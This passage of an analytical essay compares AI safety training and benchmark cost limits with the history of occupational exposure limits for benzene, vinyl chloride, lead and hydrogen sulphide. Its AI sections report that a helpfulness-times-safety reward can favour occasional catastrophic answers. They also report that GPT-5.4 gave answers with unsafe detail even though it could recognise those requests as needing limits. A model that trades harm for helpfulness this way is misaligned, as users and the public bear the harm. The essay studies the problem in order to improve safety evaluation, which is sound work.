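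The reward cannot fall below zero, so an answer that helps someone poison one person and an answer that helps someone start an epidemic could both have a safety score of 0. The reward therefore distinguishes between degrees of slight harm but not between degrees of catastrophic harm. The average reward can also be higher for a model that occasionally gives catastrophic answers than for one that never does. A model that gives perfect answers 95% of the time and catastrophic ones 5% of the time has an average reward of 0.95, while a model that always gives the safe partial answer gets 0.6.

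### What changed in the trained models

Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that were as similar as possible except for their safety training. They also compared two commercial models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. An automated judge marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

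In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from how helpfulness is scored. A bare refusal gets 1, a reply with safety advice 2, and one with useful alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or two by refusing more constructively.

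GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was also more helpful. The two models differ in design, training data and general ability, so safe-completion training may account for only part of these improvements.

Another judge, which did not see the policy, rated the unsafe answers by the severity and likelihood of harm. In both comparisons, it rated the safe-completion model's unsafe answers as less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

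These percentages are shares of the unsafe answers only, so a model could lower its percentage of severe failures by adding mild ones. If it went from 4 severe failures out of 10 to 4 out of 20, the percentage would fall from 40% to 20%, but users would be no safer. Extra mild failures do not explain the biorisk result, because GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall. Yuan and colleagues found the same shift towards milder harm on the main set of prompts when they counted all answers.

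In one category, malicious prompts about illicit activity, the controlled safe-completion model gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the refusal-trained model. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably of low severity, because the model's failures on malicious prompts overall had shifted from high severity towards low. A benchmark that reported only the failure rate would rank the refusal-trained model as safer in this category, while one that weighted failures by severity could reverse the order. The reward arithmetic would also predict these extra failures if the model sometimes gave slightly less safe answers to be more helpful.

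Human reviewers mostly agreed with the automated judges. Three to five people compared the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgment of safety instead of OpenAI's policy.

| Measure | Refusal-trained, controlled | Safe-completion, controlled | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its rival | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

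The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. These reviewers did not see the policy, so compared with the automated scores, their ratings are better evidence that the models improved by standards other than OpenAI's own.

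Neither comparison shows how much of the improvement came from grading by severity. Even the controlled experiment changed several things at once, including the kinds of response the model learned, the reward for indirect help and the penalty for violations. To isolate the effect of grading, researchers would have to train another model with the same helpfulness reward but a safety score that could only be 0 or 1.

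### High-level answers are not always safe

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, casts doubt on one part of the method. It contains 115 sets of prompts; within each set, the task stays the same while the user's apparent intent varies between benign, ambiguous and malicious. The researchers tested 20 models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Like Yuan and colleagues, they multiplied helpfulness by safety, but they scored safety as either 0 or 1. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 0.56, compared with an average of 0.42 across all models.

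They then looked at how models responded to the ambiguous prompts and how often the judge considered each kind of response unsafe.

| Response to an ambiguous request | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |

Safe-completion training teaches models to give high-level guidance on restricted topics, yet here such guidance was unsafe even more often than direct answers. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. But the models chose how to respond and may have given high-level answers to the most dangerous requests, so the table does not show that a high-level answer is more likely to be unsafe than a direct answer to the same request. The judge was also less reliable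 on ambiguous prompts. Its severity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed from human ratings by 0.78 on average, while human raters differed from one another by 0.56.

Small changes in wording often changed whether a model's answer was judged safe. Uppaal and colleagues tested five versions of each ambiguous prompt. On average, all five answers were safe in 53% of cases, all were unsafe in 21%, and the rest were mixed. GPT-5.4's safe answers to different versions were about equally helpful, but its scores varied much more once unsafe answers were included. This suggests that many of its answers are close to the threshold between safe and unsafe. Safe-completion training could produce this pattern by rewarding as much help as the policy allows, but Google's Gemini models show it too, so the pattern is only weak evidence about the effects of that training.

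When Uppaal and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what sort of response was appropriate, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal. A better definition of the threshold would not fix such failures, because the model could already classify these requests correctly and had still included unsafe detail in its answers.

### Grading without a trade between help and harm

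A graded reward does not have to let help compensate for harm. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, sort the training requests into harmful and benign before scoring the answers. For a harmful request, a judge grades the answer from 1 (no substantive harmful help) to 5 (complete fulfilment), and the reward is

(5 − grade) / 4

If the model also shows its reasoning, the judge grades the reasoning separately, and that grade makes up a quarter of the reward. A refusal that follows a fully harmful chain of reasoning receives 0.75 instead of 1. For a benign request, the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is. A more complete answer to a harmful request never receives a higher reward, so the trade in the earlier example does not arise. But the method has the same weakness as refusal training, because someone has to decide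 which requests are harmful, and there is no separate category for ambiguous requests.

Latif and colleagues trained on the finer scale because a yes-or-no reward cannot show which answers are less harmful when a prompt always produces unsafe ones. Their method reduced unsafe output in a 3-billion-parameter model using only 30 training prompts, and largely preserved its mathematical ability. They did not train a comparison model on yes-or-no rewards, and they measured the result with a yes-or-no unsafe rate. That rate would not change if an answer became less harmful but still gave substantive help with the harmful request.

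## Why were occupational exposure limits revised so often?

Safety Gym's cost limit of 25 dates only from 2019, so it can't yet show how such limits change over decades. Occupational exposure limits have a much longer record. Committees changed some of them every year, usually downwards, and a single revision could cut a limit to a half or a tenth of its previous value. A committee might cut a limit because it had been measuring the wrong kind of harm, because better data had appeared, because factories could now keep their air cleaner, or because people would no longer accept the same risk. The histories of individual substances include all four reasons, often in combination.

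### From animal tests to legal limits

Max Gruber, a hygienist in Munich, published one of the first attempts to set an exposure limit in 1883. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, he exposed two hens and twelve rabbits to carbon monoxide for up to 47 hours over three days. He concluded that the gas probably became harmful at 500 parts per million (ppm) of air, and certainly not below 200. He breathed the gas himself at 210 and 240 ppm, for three hours on two consecutive days, and noticed no effects.

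Most exposure limits set before 1940 came from short experiments on animals, which could not reveal a disease that takes years to develop. *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents* (Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel, 2011) describes a better method from the South African gold mines, where drilling filled the air with quartz dust. Investigators there compared dust counts with regular chest X-rays of the miners. Their work led to a 1916 limit of 8.5 million particles per cubic foot of air, later lowered to 5 million.

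The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), founded in 1938, is a voluntary association, not a government body. In 1941 it set up a committee to produce a single list of limits, because state and federal offices had no common list. The Synergist's *The TLV Journey* notes that scientists had evaluated very few workplace chemicals at the time, particularly for long-term effects. The committee's 1942 table listed values the states already used for 63 substances, with a note that they should not be treated as recommended safe concentrations.

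ACGIH's first adopted list, from 1946, had 148 limits by ACGIH's count and 144 by the ILO Encyclopaedia's. ACGIH called the limits "maximum allowable concentrations" until 1956, when it renamed them "threshold limit values", or TLVs. The new name implied that no harm occurs below the limit. The first published explanation of the numbers, the *Documentation of the Threshold Limit Values*, appeared in 1962. By the committee's 75th anniversary, the list covered more than 700 substances, according to a statement in ISHN, a trade magazine.

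Hygienists had intended the values as guidance for trained people using their own judgement. But in 1968 the US government wrote that year's list of about 400 chemicals into its rules for federal contractors. Congress then created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and briefly allowed it to adopt existing federal standards without the usual procedure. In 1971 OSHA turned most of the 1968 list into permissible exposure limits (PELs), which employers must obey.

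ACGIH still says its limits protect "nearly all workers", and it has added the words "over a working lifetime". Its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* warns that the values are "not fine lines between safe and dangerous conditions", but an inspector who enforces a PEL has to treat it as that kind of line.

### Benzene and vinyl chloride

The exposure limit for benzene, a component of crude oil and petrol, had one of the longest declines. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) traces the limit up to 1987, and *The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists Reduces Its Threshold Limit Value* (Dodge, 2025) reports the two cuts since then.

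| Year | Body | Limit for benzene (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ACGIH | 100 |
| 1947 | ACGIH | 50 |
| 1948 | ACGIH | 35 |
| 1957 | ACGIH | 25 |
| 1971 | OSHA | 10 |
| 1977 | ACGIH | 10 |
| 1978 | OSHA | 1 (overturned in court in 1980) |
| 1987 | OSHA | 1 |
| 1997 | ACGIH | 0.5 |
| 2023 | ACGIH | 0.02 |

The current TLV is 5,000 times lower than the first one, partly because the committee changed which harm it was trying to prevent. As late as 1976, ACGIH said its 25 ppm limit was meant to prevent serious changes in the blood. Later limits also had to protect workers from leukaemia. The 2023 limit is meant mainly to prevent damage to bone marrow, which newer studies of workers had found at lower concentrations than researchers previously thought relevant.

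New data cannot fully explain the delay. Wilhelm Hueper, a leading researcher on occupational cancer, concluded in 1942 that benzene almost certainly caused leukaemia, and Germany's limit-setting commission listed it as a human carcinogen in 1971. ACGIH proposed a limit of 10 ppm in 1968 but waited nine years to adopt it. The harmful dose was harder to establish than the link to leukaemia. ATSDR, a US public health agency, considers the link with one form of leukaemia clear but notes that many of the studies had little or no exposure monitoring.

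The US legal limit for benzene (the PEL) has not followed the latest cuts. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still lists 1 ppm averaged over eight hours and 5 ppm over 15 minutes. The share of workers counted as overexposed depends heavily on the limit used. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Impact of Revising the Benzene Threshold Exposure Limit* (2022) reports that in OSHA's sampling data, 1.6% of workers were above the PEL and 2.9% were above the TLV of 0.5 ppm, but 94.5% would have been above ACGIH's proposed TLV. The samples cover a limited range of industries, so these are not national rates.

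Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, is a clearer case of measuring the wrong harm. Its first limit was 500 ppm. In 1961 Theodore Torkelson, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, published animal tests that showed effects at 100 ppm, and recommended a limit of 50 ppm. The committee proposed that limit, but in 1966 company representatives told its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, that industrial experience suggested it might be too low. At Torkelson's suggestion, the committee postponed the change to wait for more experience. In 1971 it chose 200 ppm, after unpublished Dow findings of liver problems in workers exposed to 300 ppm.

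In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer, and that the gas had caused similar tumours in animals at 50 and 250 ppm. OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm the same year. The industry met it and soon began growing again. ACGIH lowered its limit to 5 ppm in 1977.

An experiment from 1969 shows why the earlier evidence was misleading. Six volunteers breathed an average of 59 ppm for a working day, and the researchers found no significant effect on coordination, mental performance or clinical laboratory tests. Those results may have been accurate, but no test of that kind could detect a cancer that appears years later, and the committee could not make up for that by choosing a limit carefully.

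### Lead and arsenic: limits that rose

The TLV for lead started at 0.15 milligrams per cubic metre of air and rose to 0.20 in 1957. ACGIH first explained that urine tests over long industrial experience had not indicated harmful exposure at the old limit, but it gave no reference. In later editions of the *Documentation*, it admitted that the old limit had proved "difficult to achieve in many industries", and this is the best-documented reason for the rise. An international commission recommended 0.15 in 1968. At a meeting in 1970, a General Motors hygienist told the committee that the company already used that figure, so at least one large employer had evidently found it workable. The committee then returned the limit to 0.15.

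OSHA set a legal limit of 0.05 for airborne lead in 1978. According to *Adult Lead Exposure* (Schwartz and Hu, 2006), OSHA based this number on industry claims about what ventilation and engineering could achieve. The standard also allowed workers' blood to contain up to 40 micrograms of lead per decilitre throughout their working lives. It mainly addressed effects that appear soon after high exposure, such as acute symptoms and changes in blood formation.

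Researchers later linked lead to cognitive decline and high blood pressure, and found that lead accumulated over many years mattered as well as recent exposure. Schwartz and Hu therefore recommended keeping blood lead below 20 micrograms per decilitre, with a separate limit on the accumulated dose. Ideas of a normal level had also changed. ACGIH described 80 micrograms per decilitre as normal in 1966, but the average American adult had about 15 in the 1970s and 1 or 2 when Schwartz and Hu wrote.

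The arsenic limits rose and then fell, in a sequence that doesn't look like a steady approach to a biological threshold. The committee raised its limit from 100 to 500 micrograms per cubic metre in 1948, the same year that a study found an excess of lung and skin cancer at a factory making arsenic sheep-dip. Castleman and Ziem found no explanation from the time for the increase. In 1977 ACGIH adopted two limits for arsenic trioxide, 50 in smelters and 250 elsewhere, and OSHA complained that the basis for them was unclear. OSHA issued its own limit of 10 the next year.

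### Did the limits mark thresholds at all?

A few badly chosen limits would not discredit the whole list. *But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) tested the list more broadly by going back to the studies the committee had cited.

The 1976 *Documentation* gave limits for 488 chemicals, 225 of which relied at least partly on human experience. Roach and Rappaport obtained about 80% of the published references to that experience. They kept only studies that reported how much of the substance people had breathed, how many people there were and how many had suffered the effect the limit was supposed to prevent. This left 158 groups of people and 70 substances. Half the groups had about ten members or fewer, and the largest had 1,802. Roach and Rappaport later repeated the exercise on a smaller scale for the 1986 limits.

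| | 1976 limits | 1986 limits |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with usable data | 158 | 72 |
| Substances covered | 70 | 29 |
| People affected, among those at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| r² between exposure relative to the limit and share affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| r² between the limit and the exposures in the cited studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The last two rows show how closely two quantities are related, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). If every limit marked a similar point on its substance's dose-response curve, groups exposed well above the limit should have suffered harm more often than groups exposed below it. The 1976 limits showed almost no such pattern. They were much more closely related to the concentrations that the cited studies happened to report, and a typical limit was within a factor of two of the average reported exposure.

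The 17% figure describes the committee's evidence and is not a reliable estimate of the share of all workers who were harmed. It combines mild irritation with serious disease. Among people exposed to irritants at or below the limit, 53% had effects, compared with 15% where the limit was meant to prevent damage to health. A single group of 1,182 workers exposed to tetryl, an explosive, makes up 44% of the people counted, and only 4% of them were affected. Without that group, the overall figure would be 27%. However, the 17% may be too high, because researchers are more likely to study workplaces where people have complained.

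Roach and Rappaport reread the papers on 28 substances and compared each with the aim stated in the *Documentation*, to check that they had not misread the committee's intentions. For 21 of the substances, the original studies had reported harmful effects below the limit. The limit for butyl alcohol was 50 ppm, for example, but 25 ppm had irritated the eyes, nose and throat of most of ten volunteers. ACGIH's limit for one chlorinated oil was 1 milligram per cubic metre, but seven of 14 chemical operators had developed chloracne, a skin disease, at a tenth of that level. The studies clearly supported the limit for only five substances, and ACGIH had lowered three of those limits by 1990.

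Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had set many limits near the levels industry had already achieved. They quoted a 1968 paper in which Stokinger praised industrial experience as a source of "realistic TLVs" that avoid "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". They acknowledged that they could only guess at the committee's actual reasoning.

The correlation is the weaker part of their argument. Limits and reported exposures would correlate to some extent even if the committee had considered only health, because people use and study very toxic substances at low concentrations and mild ones at high concentrations. The higher figure for 1986 is even harder to interpret, because Roach and Rappaport had looked for papers with exposures at or below the limit, and selecting papers this way itself links the two quantities. The comparison of the 28 substances does not have this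 problem, and it shows that the committee, whatever its reason, often set a limit above a concentration at which its own sources reported harm.

### Who supplied the evidence

Castleman and Ziem had investigated the committee's sources two years earlier and found that unpublished communications from companies were important for 104 of the nearly 600 substances in the 1986 *Documentation* and the only basis for 15 of them. Most of this material is now impossible to check. When New Jersey's health department asked 17 companies for copies, nine sent old documents or comments, and Stokinger recalled that some of the information had arrived by telephone.

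From 1970 the committee included employees of Dow and later DuPont, whom it listed as consultants. It gave them the main responsibility for reviewing limits on their own companies' products. Torkelson, for instance, was responsible for vinyl chloride. Hervey Elkins, a long-serving member from the Massachusetts state government, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than those used in their own plants.

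The *Documentation* also left out some important results. For an iron compound, it reported that a DuPont experiment on six rats had caused no deaths, but did not mention that all six had developed testicular atrophy. Castleman and Ziem could not determine whether DuPont had ever told the committee about the atrophy.

This is strong evidence of a conflict of interest, but it does not show how many limits were too high as a result. Deciding whether a communication had been "important" took judgement, and Castleman and Ziem accept that other experts would have drawn up slightly different lists. Industry scientists also did not always favour higher limits, and Robert Scala of Esso was the first to recommend that the committee cut the vinyl chloride limit to 50 ppm.

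The committee also had few sources of data other than companies. There was no federal regulation of hazards in general industry before 1971, and university researchers depended on companies for money and access to workplaces. Stokinger called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic". By the late 1980s the committee's annual budget was $30,000, most of it spent on travel and hotels. Excluding company data would have removed a source of bias, but for many substances it would have left almost no evidence about people.

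### The case for an imperfect limit

Committee members defended their record. Stokinger wrote in 1988 that in more than 40 years, no serious health effects had occurred where exposures stayed at or below the TLVs. Ernest Mastromatteo, the committee's chairman at the time, called the TLVs health-based recommendations.

Stokinger's claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence on benzene. Among Dow workers whose exposure averaged 5.5 ppm, researchers counted four deaths from myelogenous leukaemia, compared with an expected 0.9. Four or more deaths would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Some of those workers may have had periods of much higher exposure, but 5.5 ppm was well within the TLV throughout the period.

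Paustenbach and colleagues defend the limits more cautiously. They concede that the claim is open to dispute for substances whose limits date from before 1980 and which later turned out to cause cancer, but they have little doubt that exposure limits spared millions of people serious harm. They argue that having any goal gave engineers, managers and health staff something definite to work towards, whereas before, progress had been hard to judge. Large American companies usually reduced concentrations in their plants when they expected ACGIH or OSHA to lower a limit.

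This argument is compatible with much of what Roach and Rappaport found. A committee can set a limit near what good factories already achieve, wait for the others to catch up, and then lower it again. Each limit reduces exposure even if none is a true threshold. Workers can still be harmed between revisions, especially if their employers tell them that any concentration below the limit is safe.

Paustenbach and colleagues also explain that the committee did not try to protect the most susceptible workers because engineers and employers traditionally considered concentrations low enough to protect them unachievable or too expensive. Since the 1980s, better monitoring and robots have made stricter limits possible, so the same reasoning could now justify a lower limit without any new discovery about health.

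### Hydrogen sulphide: the same studies, three limits

Lower limits are not always better supported than higher ones. Hydrogen sulphide can kill at high concentrations, but scientists disagree about its effects at the low levels common in workplaces. *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide* (Elwood, 2021) compared the reports of three expert groups that had reviewed nearly the same studies.

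| Expert group | Eight-hour limit | Safety factor applied to 10 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| SCOEL (European Union) | 5 ppm | 2 |
| DECOS (Netherlands) | 1.6 ppm | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| ACGIH | 1 ppm | None stated, but 10 in effect |

SCOEL, DECOS and ACGIH all accepted 10 ppm as a concentration that did not damage the noses of rats. SCOEL and DECOS both halved it to allow for limited data and for differences between a laboratory and a workplace. DECOS then divided the result by three to allow for differences among people. ACGIH did not explain how it arrived at 1 ppm.

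Elwood doubts even the starting point. The next concentration the researchers tested was 30 ppm, so the rats' true threshold could be between 10 and 30 ppm. Rats breathe only through their noses, and the sensitive tissue that the gas damages lines about half of a rat's nasal cavity but only 5–10% of a human's. The experiments on people are inconsistent. One laboratory found that oxygen uptake during exercise rose at 5 ppm, then found no change at 5 ppm in a second study and a fall at 10 ppm in a third. Elwood finds no clear evidence that lower limits would protect workers better than the 5 to 10 ppm that most countries use.

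Elwood also cites large studies that found no harm to lungs, eyes, nerves or mental performance in residents of Rotorua, a New Zealand city on a geothermal field. These studies are reassuring about low exposure over many years, but they cannot settle the dispute because the highest level in the city's air, even after conversion to the equivalent dose for a working week, is 0.46 ppm, less than half the strictest proposed limit.

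The disagreement is partly about how much evidence a committee should require. In Elwood's view, only good evidence of harm among workers exposed within the current limits would reliably show that lowering the limits would improve health. Requiring such evidence protects employers from costs that may bring no benefit, but a committee that waits for it will discover some serious harms too late. For vinyl chloride, the decisive evidence of this kind was workers dying of cancer.

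### A wrong measure or a different standard

SCOEL and DECOS agreed about what hydrogen sulphide does to rats. Their limits differ only because of the extra factor of three, which reflects how far each group wanted to go to protect people who might be more sensitive, such as those with asthma. More rat experiments would not remove that difference. With vinyl chloride, the problem was limited evidence. Even someone who wanted to protect every worker would have chosen a dangerous limit if the only evidence came from single-day tests of coordination and mental performance.

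Benzene involved both problems. The committee corrected what it measured when it shifted its attention from blood changes to leukaemia. But OSHA had found no evidence of any safe level when it chose 1 ppm in 1978, so it could not derive the limit from the science and picked the lowest concentration it considered feasible. In the early 1980s, regulators used familiar workplace dangers, which carry a risk of about one in a thousand, as a yardstick for some carcinogens. Toxicological measurements cannot prove that choice right or wrong.

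Disputes over an exposure limit can be mainly about which harm it should prevent, as with formaldehyde, a preservative and a component of many glues. Formaldehyde irritates the eyes at low concentrations, and most major reviews concluded that a limit of 0.3 ppm would protect virtually everyone from this. The US Environmental Protection Agency, however, concluded that formaldehyde also causes leukaemia and a cancer of the upper throat, and that the limit should therefore be based on cancer. In *Identifying an indoor air exposure limit for formaldehyde* (2011), Golden, a consultant, argues against this, saying that inhaled formaldehyde does not get past the lining of the nose and so could not reach the bone marrow, where leukaemia begins. On this view, there is a real threshold for harm, and an indoor limit of 0.1 ppm protects people from both irritation and cancer. If the agency is right,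 a limit designed to prevent eye irritation may not be low enough to protect people from cancer.

Official definitions can hide these choices. OSHA describes today's TLVs as based solely on health, but ACGIH acknowledged in the 1940s that its limits balanced health against cost to industry. Castleman and Ziem preferred Norway's approach, which treats reviewing the evidence as a scientific task and choosing the number as a political one. The Soviet Union set stricter limits than most countries, aiming to prevent even reversible effects. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, there is little sign that factories there ever met many of these limits, so they are weak evidence of how much workers actually breathed.

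### Why legal limits lag

OSHA calls many of its permissible exposure limits "outdated and inadequate". Its *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) reports that, with few exceptions, the limits had not changed since 1971. They covered about 470 substances, while the Environmental Protection Agency was collecting reports on more than 7,600 chemicals that companies made or imported in large quantities.

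OSHA has sometimes acted before ACGIH, adopting a stricter limit for vinyl chloride three years earlier and one for asbestos two years earlier. Much of its later delay goes back to a dispute over benzene. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned OSHA's limit of 1 ppm because the agency had not first shown that workers faced a "significant risk" at the existing limit of 10 ppm. The ruling meant that OSHA needed evidence of such a risk, and that the lack of a known safe level was not enough. OSHA then carried out a quantitative assessment of the cancer risk and reissued the 1 ppm limit in 1987, nine years after first issuing it.

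OSHA must also show that a new limit is technically and economically feasible. The necessary equipment must exist or be something industry can reasonably develop, and the cost must not threaten an industry's long-term profits or greatly alter its competitive structure. In 1989 OSHA issued a single rule that lowered 212 limits and added 164 new ones. Industry groups and trade unions challenged it. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown in enough detail that each limit would remove a significant risk and was feasible in every industry that used the chemical.

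A PEL can force a company to rebuild a plant, so it is reasonable to ask for reasons that a court can examine, particularly since ACGIH had documented some of the numbers poorly. But OSHA adopted the old limits in bulk without these analyses, and it has to produce a full set for each substance before it can replace a limit. A poorly supported limit therefore stays in force until the agency has assembled a well-supported alternative.

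OSHA now publishes its limits beside those of California, ACGIH and the federal research institute for workplace safety, and advises employers to consider using the alternatives. It warns that exposure above some of these alternative limits may be hazardous even when it is legal. ACGIH can revise its limits, called TLVs, more quickly than OSHA because it does not have to consider feasibility. For the same reason, it advises governments not to turn TLVs into law without further analysis. Regulators elsewhere also hesitate to make large cuts. WorkSafeBC, which sets limits in British Columbia, postponed its decision on the new benzene TLV until it had done its own review of the health studies.

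## What do exposure limits suggest for AI benchmarks, and where does the comparison fail?

Besides eight-hour averages, hygienists set limits on short peaks and on doses that build up over years. They also use rules for mixtures, accepted levels of risk, and notes on whom a limit does not protect. Each of these addresses a weakness that a benchmark's cost limit or pass mark may share.

Other writers have looked for lessons about AI in older kinds of risk regulation. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* draws on nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* draws on chemicals and radiation. Neither compares workplace exposure limits with the costs and pass marks in benchmarks, so the comparison here is original and untested.

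### Limits on peaks

US law limits a worker's average benzene exposure to 1 ppm over eight hours and 5 ppm over any 15 minutes. A worker who breathes 16 ppm for 15 minutes and clean air for the rest of an eight-hour shift has an average exposure of 16 × 15/480 = 0.5 ppm. This average is half the eight-hour limit, but the 15-minute exposure is more than three times the short-term limit.

ACGIH uses short-term limits to prevent effects such as irritation, lasting tissue damage and drowsiness that could cause an accident. For fast-acting substances it sets a ceiling, which exposure should never exceed. For the many substances that have only a daily limit, its default rule lets exposure rise above three times that limit for up to 15 minutes at a time, at most four times a day and an hour apart. The average over any 15 minutes must never exceed five times the limit. The rule was originally based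 on statistics. In a well-controlled process, about 5% of short-term readings exceed 3.13 times the typical reading, so larger or more frequent peaks suggest that the process is out of control.

A similar rule would be easy to add to Safety Gym. Fifteen minutes is 1/32 of an eight-hour shift, which corresponds to about 31 steps of a 1,000-step episode. A cost limit of 25 allows an average of about 0.8 unsafe steps in every 31, and five times that is 3.9, so a robot could take at most three unsafe steps in any 31. A robot that enters a danger zone for one step in every 40 would pass, while one that spends 25 steps in a row inside would fail, although both have a total cost of 25.

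This rule limits how closely unsafe steps can be bunched together, but a yes-or-no cost still doesn't measure how far into the danger zone the agent goes. A ceiling on depth would limit this. In the earlier example of two routes, a ceiling halfway to the centre would rule out the deep route and allow the shallow one. The designer would need a second event threshold, but not a formula for how harm grows with depth. An agent could still learn to travel just short of the ceiling.

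The equivalent for language models is a separate limit on severe violations. AILuminate's top grade allows violations in up to 0.1% of answers, however severe. A ceiling could deny that grade to any system that gave even one catastrophic answer. But a ceiling needs a different kind of testing from an average, as ACGIH points out for air samples. To be 95% confident that severe failures occur in fewer than one answer in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 representative answers with no severe failures.

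### Doses that add up

Lead stays in the body for years, so a daily average is a poor measure of a worker's total burden. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Dose-Response Relationship between Cumulative Occupational Lead Exposure and the Associated Health Damages*, studied 1,745 workers at a Chinese smelter between 1988 and 2008. They added up each worker's yearly average exposures and compared the totals with diagnoses of lead poisoning. They then estimated the total at which an extra 10% of workers would be poisoned, and took the lower end of its confidence interval.

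For lead dust, this cumulative exposure came to 0.68 milligram-years per cubic metre, which is the concentration multiplied by years of exposure. A worker exposed at the US legal limit for airborne lead, 0.05 milligrams per cubic metre, would reach that total in less than 14 years. Spread over 30 years, the same total corresponds to about 0.02 milligrams per cubic metre. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend a separate limit on cumulative exposure. Their totals are estimates, because the samplers stood at fixed points in the plant instead of moving with the workers.

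Benchmarks usually reset their running total of harm to zero at the start of each episode or conversation. That is reasonable if the harm ends when the episode or conversation does, but some harms carry over. An assistant that reveals a different minor detail about the same person in each of 20 conversations could pass a privacy test every time and still expose that person's identity.

A cumulative limit also applies to the total exposure of each person, whereas a benchmark measures cost for each system that does harm. Ten robots that each stay within their limit can together expose the same worker to ten times the harm allowed from one. The cost rate that Ray and colleagues recommend adds up cost over all of training, but it does so for the algorithm and doesn't track how much harm any one person received.

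Mixtures raise a similar problem, because a worker may breathe several substances at once, each below its own limit. For substances with similar effects, OSHA divides each concentration C by its limit L and adds the results:

E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + …

The index adds up each exposure as a fraction of its limit, and a total above 1 is a cause for concern. Two solvents, each at 60% of its limit, give 1.2. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) uses this index to test language models on scenarios in which several readings are high but none exceeds its own threshold.

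The same formula could combine the costs for several kinds of harm in safe reinforcement learning. Separate limits stop an agent from trading one kind of harm for another, but they let it use every allowance in full. With five kinds of harm and a limit of 25 for each, the total could reach 125. Dividing each cost by its limit and capping the sum at 1 would prevent this, but it would also allow trades again, at a rate set by the limits. One unit of a harm with a limit of 1 would count as much as 25 units of a harm with a limit of 25, so the designer would have to set the limits according to how serious each harm is.

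### When no level is safe

To set an exposure limit, toxicologists usually take the highest dose that caused no observed harm and, as Nielsen (2008) explains, divide it by an uncertainty factor. This method fails for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA directly, because toxicologists generally accept that any dose carries some risk. According to Safe Work Australia's *Non-threshold based genotoxic carcinogens* (2018), expert committees in the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands set no health-based limits for such chemicals. Regulators instead choose an acceptable cancer risk and calculate the corresponding concentration.

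The choice of risk level makes a large difference. Korchevskiy, in *The Safety Threshold*, compares the levels that different authorities use. The last column below applies them to an invented robot, assuming that each unsafe step has a one-in-ten-million chance of seriously injuring a worker and that the worker spends 10,000 episodes near the robot over a career.

| Authority | Accepted lifetime risk | Cost limit per episode for the robot |
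|---|---|---|
| OSHA | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| European Union chemicals law (workers) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

Under the same assumptions, a limit of 25 would give the worker about a 1 in 40 chance of a serious injury. The assumptions are arbitrary, but they show that to justify a cost limit, a designer would have to know how often an unsafe step leads to injury, how many steps a person is exposed to, and how much risk is acceptable. Research can answer the first two questions, but the third is a choice about how much each person's safety is worth.

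Yu and colleagues attempt a similar calculation for a language model, measuring harm in money. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of a benchmark's copyright tests. They multiply this by the share of queries that try to get round a model's safeguards (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. The result is roughly $10,000 a year. With a million daily users, it would be 100 to 1,000 times higher. They present this as an order-of-magnitude illustration, but it shows why one pass mark cannot suit every developer, since a failure rate that is tolerable for a small service may do a great deal of damage on a large one.

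Exposure limits also suggest a counterpart to the uncertainty factor. Because a benchmark covers only some of the ways a system can fail, evaluators could treat its failure rate as a lower bound on the real one and add a safety margin. The size of the margin would have to come from expert judgment or from data on how much more often systems fail in use than on the benchmark.

### Exceptions, reasons and dates

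ACGIH lists age, genetics, medication and existing illness among the reasons its limits do not protect every worker. It also notes that an earlier exposure can make a person more sensitive to the next, and its tables mark substances that can cause this sensitisation.

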